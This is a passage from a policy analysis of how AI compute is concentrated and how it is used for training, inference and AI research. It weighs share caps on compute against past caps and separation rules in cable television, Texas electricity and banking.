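A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the whole slump. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using nine-tenths as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, a gap that should have set it back about two weeks. Google doesn't publish how it divides its compute, so DeepMind's researchers may have had a smaller share by the summer, but the departures and a run of failed candidates are at least as plausible a cause. It also isn't clear that new chips ended the slump. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but most of those would have arrived too late to train Argon.

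Google always had enough compute to try again. A company with a quarter of the world's chips can recover from a failed flagship model and the loss of many researchers, and be near the front again within months. Like SpaceX when it rented out Colossus 1, Google is an integrated company that supplied a competitor with chips instead of withholding them, and it did so while its own researchers waited for compute.

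### Developers with a tenth of the compute

Comparing American and Chinese developers is a better test, because the gap in compute is much larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

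Their models do far better than expected for their budgets. The table gives Epoch AI's published data on training compute and index scores for five models. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
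| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with about 1/11 of the training compute. It also slightly outscored Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the training compute. The margins of error overlap for all the models except GPT-4, so their exact order means little, but if compute were all that mattered, differences in compute this large ought to show up clearly in the scores.

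How far such developers lag depends on the test. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models from any country were four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity they were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

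Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced part of its index with harder and mostly private tests in October, the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

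Running the formula backwards provides a check on these figures. If a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and is nine months behind, effective compute must be growing about 22-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency would have to grow about 5.4-fold, which is well within the range of published estimates. A lag of only four months would require efficiency to grow 250-fold a year, which is hard to believe. So either the public tests overstate these developers' capabilities or the developers have some source of help that the formula leaves out, and probably both are true.

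### Copying and distillation

Once a developer has shown that something works, others can copy the idea without repeating the failed attempts. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several other developers built their own within months. DeepSeek probably used about a tenth as much compute to train its reasoning model, R1, as OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

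Distillation goes further by letting a developer train its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This takes surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has a similar complaint about someone who sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts.

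Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold gap in compute, but not a tenfold one. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can perform as if it had four-tenths. At threefold growth in efficiency, its lag then falls from eleven months to a little over four, which is close to the lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models.

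However, small models can learn only a limited amount through distillation. R1 answered 71.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A distilled model that uses roughly as many parameters per token answered 62.1 percent correctly, and one that uses about a twenty-fifth as many answered 33.8 percent. Distillation also can't make a follower's model better than the one it learns from, and reasoning over long tasks still seems to require developers to do a lot of their own reinforcement learning.

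Most importantly, the leader can stop helping its rivals catch up. Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards against requests that look like distillation. A company that used its best model only internally would leave its rivals nothing to distil and far less to imitate. The four-month lag therefore reflects leaders selling anyone access to models nearly as good as their best. If they stopped, a developer with a tenth of the compute might lag by the seven to eleven months that the formula gives, or by more if it also had worse methods.

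### Do experiments or ideas limit progress?

The leader's extra compute allows it to do larger training runs. If developers find new methods mainly through large experiments, that compute also gives the leader better methods, and the table of lags understates its advantage. If new methods depend mainly on clever people, a small laboratory has a fair chance of finding the next one.

Some evidence suggests that more compute helps companies improve their AI by letting them run more experiments. Like OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI have spent more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying other developers hasn't removed their need to experiment. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis similarly says researchers need a lot of chips "to experiment on new ideas at a big enough scale".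 The Transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. But those companies also had many of the best researchers, so it is unclear from their record whether compute or talent explains these advances.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study described by Epoch AI, compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design that it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so the same invention gave a larger benefit to anyone who could use it at a larger scale. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new methods may therefore come from a few old ones that become more useful as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points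 out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without that growth. But the study's largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and its conclusions about frontier models assume that the trend continues in runs 100,000 times larger.

There is also fairly good evidence that new ideas improve capability. DeepSeek invented widely admired methods for using less memory and for doing reinforcement learning with less compute, perhaps because its compute was limited. That fits the earlier finding from the study of past algorithms that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow such discoveries dramatically. Better training data may also explain much of the recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency would have risen about a millionfold between them at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year. Their designs don't differ enough to account for that. Developers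 have spent billions of dollars on data, and capabilities kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little. A company needs money to buy data, but it doesn't need to own a large share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI leans towards the view that AI progress is limited by the compute available for experiments. It thinks a shortage of compute would hold back even AI systems that had taken over the research, though it doesn't rule out very rapid progress without more chips. The most direct test would be to give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and see how much each discovers. Frontier developers already ration chips among their teams, so they may have a good idea of the answer.

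## How much power comes from running models rather than training them?

A company that has trained a model can run millions of copies of it at once, so much of its power may come from inference. Running a popular model also takes more computation over time than training it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's inference chips performed about 10^25 operations a day, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, so OpenAI used about as much computation running its models for a week as it did training GPT-5. A cap on training runs would have applied to GPT-5's training but not to anything OpenAI did with the model afterwards.

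A trained model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing, and only the supply of chips limits how many copies can run. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei as writing that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A developer can also run fewer copies and give each one more computing time, which helps with hard problems. Or it can use the copies for AI research, having them write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model.

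### How OpenAI divides its compute

Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and training $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, inference took 23 percent of compute spending instead of 26.

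Spending on research and training then rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Spending on inference grew faster, from $150 million a month in 2024 to about $800 million a month from August to December 2025, based on the estimate of $4 billion for those five months in Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that, in theory, developers should spend comparable amounts on training and inference if they can get the same performance from either.

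Figures for other frontier developers are harder to find. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it in the third quarter. But Sacra, which researches private companies, points out that this total includes more than the cost of serving customers. The total also doesn't show how much went to research.

The split also understates how much inference OpenAI does, because some of it counts as research. This includes a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning and the staff's use of coding agents.

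### From chips to workers

To estimate how much AI labour a stock of chips can supply, one can compare what the chips write in a day with what a model must write to do a skilled worker's daily work:

AI workers = chips × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens needed for one worker's day

Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. That is equal to about 344,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

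How many tokens a chip can generate depends heavily on how much input the model has to process first. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and adjusts the results to match real measurements. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of agents, they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million.

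To estimate how many tokens a worker's day takes, Epoch AI uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. The table combines these figures for OpenAI's inference chips.

| Input per request | Tokens per chip per second | Tokens per day, all chips | Workers, at 8 million tokens a day | Workers, at 800,000 tokens a day |
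|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,880 | 175 trillion | 22 million | 220 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,760 | 52 trillion | 6.5 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 147 | 4.4 trillion | 550,000 | 5.5 million |

The middle estimate in the table is about 21 million workers, but the highest is 400 times the lowest. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because an agent in a long session mostly rereads what it has already read, and the chips can store the results instead of repeating the work. In the agent sessions collected for a speed test in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the chips could reuse stored work more than 95 percent of the time.

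Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It started from 480,000 H100-equivalents generating about 19 trillion tokens a day, and combined two ways of converting tokens into workers. The first, based on METR's tasks, gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The second assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which gives 80 million workers.

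The newer figure of 21 million is three times as high because it assumes 1.8 times as much compute and 1.5 times as many tokens per unit of compute. It also assumes that the chips are busy all day, whereas Epoch AI based its figure partly on how many messages ChatGPT actually sent. A much older approach is to divide the compute by the processing power of a human brain, often put at 10^15 operations per second. By that method, OpenAI's compute was equivalent to only about 100,000 workers in 2025.

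Estimates for the whole world vary just as much. The memory chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running top models at once, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) therefore equates these agents to 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could match the working hours of 8 billion people.

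01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million digital employees worldwide. But it estimates that each could write as much code or as many documents as 10 to 100 people, which would make them equivalent to 68 to 680 million human workers. With ordinary desktop software, they would be no faster than people, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task. So part of the disagreement is about whether to count agents or the work they do.

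A 25 percent share cap would let one developer hold that share of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate. If the developer used all of it to run agents, the agents would supply the working hours of 35 to 175 million people. That amount would keep growing even without new chips, because models are getting cheaper to run. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, although part of that decline comes from better hardware.

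These figures cover only the kinds of work that AI can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses, so running millions of them won't necessarily solve a problem that a thousand couldn't.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord was early to ask how a shift towards inference would affect AI governance. His paper *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, which gives users better answers, from inference during training, which helps produce the next model.

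Ord expected rules based on training compute to derail if most of the growth came at deployment. A developer could train a model below the threshold and then make it more capable by letting it think for longer. Open-weight models would matter less, since anyone who downloads or steals one still needs the chips to run it well. The first human-level models would also have less impact, because few copies could run if each one was expensive. Developers would have less need for data centres that use a lot of power, because they can spread inference over many sites more easily than a single training run. In a revised version from October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord wrote more cautiously that the importance of open models would fall "somewhat".

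The prediction about training thresholds has held up well. Quilici and colleagues report that long, multi-step agent work now dominates the traffic on chips that serve customers. A regulator who looked only at training runs would have seen OpenAI's training compute fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and missed that its inference grew several-fold.

The expected delay in the impact of human-level models may be short. If costs keep falling at the present rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year. Few people could afford the first human-level agents, but a developer with many chips might be running large numbers of them a year or two later. In the meantime, the developers with the most chips would have most of the copies, so high running costs could make power more concentrated even if they reduced the total impact.

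Ord was right that possessing the model isn't enough. A small company with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, can't run it at anything like the scale at which OpenAI runs its own models. But open-weight models are cheap to run, which is why Li and Bye's highest estimate uses one. There is little sign yet of a move away from data centres that use a lot of electricity. SpaceX more than doubled the computing power of its two Colossus sites in the first half of 2026.

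### AI that works on AI

Ord thought the effects of more inference during training were harder to predict. A developer can let a model think about a problem for a long time, keep the best answers and train the next model to produce them quickly. That model can then think for longer and find even better answers. Most of the compute used to improve the model this way goes to inference that doesn't serve customers.

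Developers are also using finished models to do their research, but the evidence on how much this helps is uneven. Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). But more code doesn't mean proportionally faster research. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. That estimate predates the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research, but would claim that it could.

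The companies expect this to change. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share sale filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) is the best-known forecast of how a leading developer would then divide its compute. It allocates only 5 to 10 percent to running the AI researchers, 35 percent to their experiments, and 20 percent to synthetic training data, with the rest going to customers and final training runs. If that is right, running the AI researchers would take a small share of compute, and a cap would be useful mainly for restricting the chips available for their experiments.

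### Which cap would cover inference?

If the AI 2027 forecast is right, a cap on training runs would do little more than limit the size of the final model, which would make every copy less capable.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human goes further and proposes limiting how fast an AI system can run to 10^20 operations per second. This would hardly affect one copy of a model. If the model needs 300 billion operations per token, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, a copy that writes 100 tokens a second uses 3 × 10^13 operations per second. About three million copies would fit under the limit.

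Much therefore depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre describes it as connected neural networks and other software, which suggests that a million agents working together on one project would count as one. But OpenAI had the equivalent of about 17 times the limit at the end of 2025, so it could have run about 17 separate systems at full speed. An inspector would have to decide whether systems that read one another's results overnight were really separate. The speed limit suits Aguirre's purpose of stopping any one system from running away to superintelligence, but it does much less to stop one company from having most of the world's AI labour.

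A cap on a developer's total compute avoids the question of what counts as one system. It covers training, experiments and every running copy, so moving chips from one use to another doesn't change the total. But the developer decides how to divide its allowance, and could put everything into AI research, the use most likely to worry a government. Amodei's "speed limit" deals with that use directly, but it doesn't limit how many copies can run after the waiting period.

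### Should customers' use count?

About a billion people use OpenAI's products and decide what the models work on, but OpenAI directs the work when its own researchers start a thousand agents. If the fear is that one company will command a huge workforce, there is a good case for counting only the compute the company directs itself.

Counting both could even backfire. A developer that has reached its cap and wants more chips for research could get them by turning customers away, so the cap would encourage it to use a larger share of its compute for its own purposes. The cap would also penalise a company for being popular, which makes little sense if the company sells its services to anyone.

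But a developer can quickly reassign its chips from customers to its own projects. A developer with 4 million H100-equivalents that uses 70 percent of them for customers directs the other 1.2 million itself. If it stopped serving customers, it would have more than three times as much compute for its own projects, without buying a chip or building a data centre. It would lose its revenue, but it might be able to keep operating for years. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, which would pay for more than three years of compute at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. It has committed to spending far more in future, so the money would run out sooner, but a developer that expected to gain a decisive lead within a year might think the loss worthwhile.

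Developers also keep some control over the work they do for customers, because they choose whom to serve and how the model behaves, and can cut off a customer at any time. A share cap should therefore count both the compute used for customers and the compute a developer uses for its own purposes, with a second, lower limit on the developer's own use. For example, it might allow a developer 25 percent of the world's compute in total and 8 percent for its own purposes. A developer at the upper limit would then have to use at least two-thirds of its compute for customers, and turning them away would not legally allow it to use more for itself.

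A limit like this needs a careful definition of "customer". Otherwise, a developer could set up an affiliate that buys access to its models and does research on its behalf, or give outside scientists free access in return for their results. Reinforcement learning should count as the developer's own use even when the tasks come from customers' conversations, because the developer keeps the improved model.

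### What a cloud provider could see

An independent cloud provider knows how many chips a developer rents from it, and can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. That is enough for the provider to enforce its part of a cap on total compute. It could probably also recognise a large training run, because thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and constantly exchange data.

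Reinforcement learning would be harder to identify because so much of it is inference. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach only 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in earlier stages of training. A provider that saw thousands of chips running at 15 percent couldn't tell from that alone whether they were serving customers or training a new model.

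The cloud provider also could not easily tell whose work an agent was doing. A customer's coding agent and the developer's own may run the same model on the same chips. If customers' requests go through the developer's servers first, the provider's only client is the developer, and it has no list of the people behind the requests. The time of day might give a clue, since people in most industries use the models less at night, but agents increasingly work overnight for both customers and developers.

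The cloud provider can see much more when it sells the model itself. Microsoft has the accounts of the cloud customers who use OpenAI's models through it, and can count the tokens each one buys. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doesn't control that compute. A government that wanted to keep customers' use separate could require developers to sell more of their inference through cloud providers.

Special hardware could fill some of the gaps. Aguirre describes chips that meter how much training or inference they perform and need a new licence when the allowance runs out. The chips could report these amounts without giving inspectors access to the data or the model. But a meter counts operations, so its readings wouldn't show whether they were run for a customer or for the developer.

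To separate the developer's own use from its customers' use, an auditor would have to compare the total with the developer's records of what it served to customers, including those who pay nothing. The remainder would be the developer's own use. A cloud provider has no right to see those records today.

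## What happened when other industries used separation and share caps?

American lawmakers have tried both vertical separation and share caps in cable television, electricity and banking. The share caps survived in Texas electricity and in banking, where legislators wrote the percentage into law. In cable television, they left the percentage to an agency, and a court rejected the agency's cap twice. None of the three industries has a strict separation rule in force today.

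| Industry | Separation | Share cap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television | From 1993, a cable company could fill at most 40% of its channels with networks it had a stake in | From 1993, no company could serve more than 30% of subscribers nationwide | A court rejected both limits in 2001 and a new version of the cap in 2009 |
| Texas electricity | From 2002, separate companies for power plants, wires and retail sales, which may have the same owner | From 2002, no company may own and control more than 20% of generating capacity | Both remain in force |
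| Banking | From 1933, banks that took deposits could not be affiliated with firms that dealt mainly in securities | Since 1994 and 2010, no bank may pass 10% of national deposits or liabilities through certain acquisitions | Congress ended the separation in 1999, and the caps remain |

### Where cable television's 30 percent came from

A new cable network, such as a news or film channel, needs cable companies to carry it. Congress feared that a few large companies could make a network fail by refusing, so in the Cable Act of 1992 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop them from unfairly blocking programmes from reaching viewers. As the FCC later noted, Congress also recognised that viewers could benefit when one company owned many cable systems. To balance that benefit against the risk of blocking, the FCC capped each company at 30 percent of subscribers.

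To justify that number in 1999, the FCC estimated how much of the market had to stay open to a new network after the largest companies had turned it down:

open share = share of all subscribers the network needs ÷ fraction of a carrier's subscribers it reaches

cap = (100% − open share) ÷ number of companies that refuse

The second quantity in the first formula matters because cable companies rarely deliver a network they carry to every home. In 2008, after losing in court, the FCC repeated the calculation with new numbers.

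| Step | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a network needs | 15 million | 19 million |
| All cable and satellite subscribers | 80 million | 96 million |
| Share the network needs | 19%, rounded up to 20% | 20% |
| Fraction of a carrier's subscribers it reaches | 50% | 27% |
| Open share | 40% | 70% |
| Companies assumed to refuse | Two | One |
| Cap | 30% | 30% |

The judges noticed that the cap came out the same even though almost every input had changed, as had the number of companies that the FCC assumed would refuse.

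### Why the court rejected the limits

In the first of the two rulings, *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals accepted that the government could stop a single company from destroying a network. If a network needed 40 percent of the market to survive, that would justify capping each company's share at 60 percent. To justify a 30 percent cap, the FCC had to assume that the two largest companies would both refuse to carry the network, and it had no evidence that companies were colluding or were likely to. If they refused independently, they were making ordinary editorial choices, which the law didn't treat as unfair.

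The FCC had also argued that a 30 percent cap guaranteed at least four cable companies, and therefore more variety. The same arithmetic makes a 25 percent compute cap attractive. The judges replied that Congress had authorised the FCC to make sure that a network had two possible outlets, but not to break up the industry further just for the sake of variety.

The judges were harsher about the limit on a company's own networks, writing that the FCC seemed to have "plucked the 40% limit out of thin air". They didn't expect the FCC to prove that 40 percent was better than 39 or 41, but it hadn't explained why 50 was too high or 30 too low. It had even cited a report that none of the five largest cable companies showed a pattern of favouring its own networks.

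The second ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), concerned competition from satellite television. In 2001 the court had told the FCC to consider how this competition weakened the cable companies. By 2009, satellite companies served about a third of all subscribers, and almost half of their customers had switched from cable. A cable company that refused to carry a popular network therefore risked losing viewers. The FCC included satellite customers in the total number of subscribers but left satellite competition out of the rest of its model, partly because it was difficult to measure. The court held that this difficulty did not excuse ignoring something so clearly relevant, and it struck down the cap without giving the FCC a third chance to justify it.

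Comcast had only 25 percent of subscribers at the time, according to *Court rejects cap on cable market share* (Yao, 2009). It could sue because one of its executives swore that it would have pursued a particular acquisition without the cap. A cap can thus change what a company does before the company reaches it.

It is hard to say whether the cap did any good. The number of cable networks grew about fivefold between 1992 and 2009, but the FCC had suspended enforcement of the subscriber cap until 2000, and the court rejected it the next year. Satellite and digital technology more likely explain the growth. The FCC never replaced the limit on a company's own networks either. It asked for comments on a new limit but found too little evidence to set a number, according to the Federal Register (2020). A rule requiring cable companies to keep records for enforcing the old limit remained in effect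 until 2020, though the FCC knew of only one time in 26 years that anyone had invoked it.

### How Texas counts power plants

A Texas utility used to generate electricity, carry it and sell it to households. The Texas Legislature's *Restructuring of Electric Utility Industry*, a 1999 chapter of the state's utilities code, made each utility split these activities among three companies by January 2002, though one holding company could still own all three. The company that carries the electricity must offer competitors the same terms as its sister companies, keep separate accounts, and have its offices in a different building or at least on a different floor, but the companies may share lawyers, accountants and lobbyists. A similar rule for AI would make Amazon put AWS and its Nova models in separate subsidiaries.

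No generating company may own and control more than 20 percent of the capacity in its region. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Share of Installed Generation Capacity* (2000) defines a company's share roughly as

share = (its plants + its affiliates' plants + its imports − capacity it must auction) ÷ (all plants + all possible imports)

The total includes plants that companies run for their own use and plants due to start operating within 12 months. It leaves out generators of one megawatt or less.

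The commission's staff also have to decide how much a wind or solar farm counts, since neither can always run at full power. Roth (2025), in *Estimate of Installed Generation Capacity in ERCOT*, counted solar farms at 71 percent of their rated capacity, down from 76 percent a year earlier, so a solar company's share could shrink even if it closed nothing. Wind farms counted at 55 percent on the coast, 28 percent in the Panhandle and 21 percent elsewhere. The grid operator, ERCOT, had just adopted another method for its own planning, but the staff thought the old one fitted the rule better. A regulator would need similar but more precise discounts for AI chips, which also deliver less than their rated speed.

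Roth arrived at a total of 136,423 megawatts, so one company could hold about 27,285 megawatts. Another rule exempts companies with less than 5 percent from some oversight of market power. The total for that rule was 98,702 megawatts, because it left out imports and renewable plants that operators can't control. A company with 20,000 megawatts of gas plants would have about 15 percent of the first total and 20 percent of the second. Texas has been able to use both totals because each has a written definition and a stated purpose.

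A company above 20 percent must submit a plan for getting back under it. It can sell plants, swap them for plants in another region, auction the right to their output, or sell that right for at least four years. The commission can change the plan but cannot force the company to sell plants. In the market's first years, large utilities also had to auction rights to at least 15 percent of their capacity, and their own affiliates could not buy those rights. The buyers decided when the plants ran but owned no part of them. The auctioned capacity no longer counted towards the owner's share under the cap. This supports counting rented AI chips towards the tenant's share, because the tenant decides what the chips do.

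The words "own and control" leave a gap, however, because a company might control a plant through a contract without owning it. A 2007 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended the cap to companies that own plants, control them, or do any combination of the two, but the law still has the older wording. A compute cap with that wording might not cover OpenAI at all, because OpenAI controls a great many chips but owns almost none.

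### Banking's wall and its 10 percent limits

After the bank failures of the early 1930s, Congress separated ordinary banking from the securities business in the Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall. A bank that took deposits could no longer underwrite most corporate securities (buy them from the issuer and sell them to investors). It also couldn't be affiliated with a firm "engaged principally" in that business. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

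One purpose of the Glass-Steagall Act was to stop banks from selling bad securities to their own depositors. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994), by the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan, found that before 1933, securities underwritten by banks' affiliates defaulted less often than comparable ones underwritten by independent firms. The conflict of interest existed, but investors seem to have known about it, and banks protected their reputations by choosing safer issues. A cloud company likewise has a motive to mistreat competing AI developers, but it may also have reasons not to, as Google's and SpaceX's large supply deals with Anthropic suggest.

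The law barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in the restricted business, and that wording eventually let banks enter the business through affiliates. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate was not principally engaged in the business if it earned no more than 5 percent of its revenue there. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. Banks also moved their government bond trading, which the law had always allowed, into these affiliates. That increased the affiliates' total revenue, so the same percentage permitted more of the restricted business.

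In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned an insurer and a securities firm. Travelers became a bank holding company, which gave it at least two years to sell businesses that such companies couldn't own. The merged company was betting that Congress would change the law before the sales were due, and Congress did so in 1999.

Congress has limited how much banks can grow through mergers. A 1994 law bars a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. A 2010 law similarly bars mergers that would give one financial company more than 10 percent of the liabilities of all financial companies. Neither law stops a bank from growing by attracting more customers. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both passed 10 percent of deposits.

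Both limits also make an exception for rescuing failing banks. JPMorgan Chase was already above 10 percent when it bought the collapsed First Republic Bank in 2023. Regulators wanted a quick, safe sale, and the largest bank could offer one. A compute cap would face the same pressure for exceptions in a crash, when the developers with the most chips might be the only ones able to take over a bankrupt competitor's data centres.

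### Justifying a percentage for AI

If Congress asked an agency to choose a compute cap, the agency would have to do something like the FCC's calculation. It could start from how far behind the second-largest developer may safely fall. The earlier formula for a follower's lag, rearranged, gives the largest share that keeps the lag to t years, where r is the second developer's share and g and a are the yearly growth in compute and in efficiency:

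cap = r × (g × a)^t

Suppose the second-largest developer has 10 percent of compute, compute grows fourfold a year, and the government will tolerate a lag of six months. The cap is 35 percent if efficiency grows threefold a year and 63 percent if it grows tenfold. With a four-month lag, the caps are 23 and 34 percent. An agency could therefore defend almost any cap between 23 and 63 percent, and a company that wanted a higher cap would only need to cite a higher estimate of efficiency growth.

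The company could also point to open-weight developers, much as Comcast pointed to satellite television. Those developers do well with little compute, so a large share of compute might seem to give little power. The agency could reasonably answer that the developers depend partly on copying models that the leaders could stop selling. But the FCC's reasons for discounting satellite also sounded reasonable, and the judges asked for data.

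The hardest requirement for an agency to meet would be showing that the harm is real. The FCC could not show a single case of collusion among cable companies. Nobody has gained a decisive lead through AI, and a rule adopted after someone had would come too late, so the agency would have to argue from forecasts and general reasoning about the technology.

In 2009, judges found the FCC's cable cap "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that applies to federal agencies in general, so an agency's cap on AI chips could be challenged on the same ground. The ruling didn't rest on free speech, an issue on which courts might review an AI rule less strictly. Cable companies have a constitutional right to free speech, so the FCC had to show that its limits restricted no more speech than necessary. A limit on chips is further from speech than a limit on an audience, although AI developers would probably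 claim the same protection.

Congress could avoid much of this by writing the percentage into the law. The judges in the cable cases said they defer to Congress's predictions, and nobody had to derive the 20 percent cap in Texas or the 10 percent cap in banking from a model. A wrong number is harder to correct once it is in a statute, but a share cap needs fewer corrections than a fixed threshold.

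### Growth without mergers

Two of the three share caps mainly restricted mergers. The banking limits do this explicitly, while the cable cap did it through the way the FCC counted customers. To encourage competition, the FCC didn't count new customers a cable company won by laying cable in another company's territory. It also didn't count customers in areas where a company received its franchise after October 1999. As a result, the cap mostly affected companies that grew by buying others. *The Commission's Cable Horizontal and Vertical Ownership Limits* (2008) ended the first exception, a year and a half before the court struck down the whole cap.

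There is a good argument for treating the two kinds of growth differently. A company that lays a new cable or builds a power plant adds to what customers can buy, whereas a merger only changes who owns existing assets. Courts and legislators are also reluctant to punish a company for attracting customers.

In AI, a cap with this exception would restrict very little. If the world's compute triples every year and companies retire few chips, two-thirds of the chips running at the end of a year will have come online that year. After three years, 96 percent will have come online since the start of the period. OpenAI has grown mainly by renting new capacity, and it could reach 25 percent of the world's compute without buying any companies. A merger rule would have some value because it would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from combining, but ordinary competition law might already do that.

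The Texas cap is the better model because it applies no matter how a company acquires its plants. Texas also reviews any merger that would give the combined company more than 10 percent of capacity. The commission must approve the merger unless it breaks the 20 percent cap, so the review mainly gives officials advance notice.

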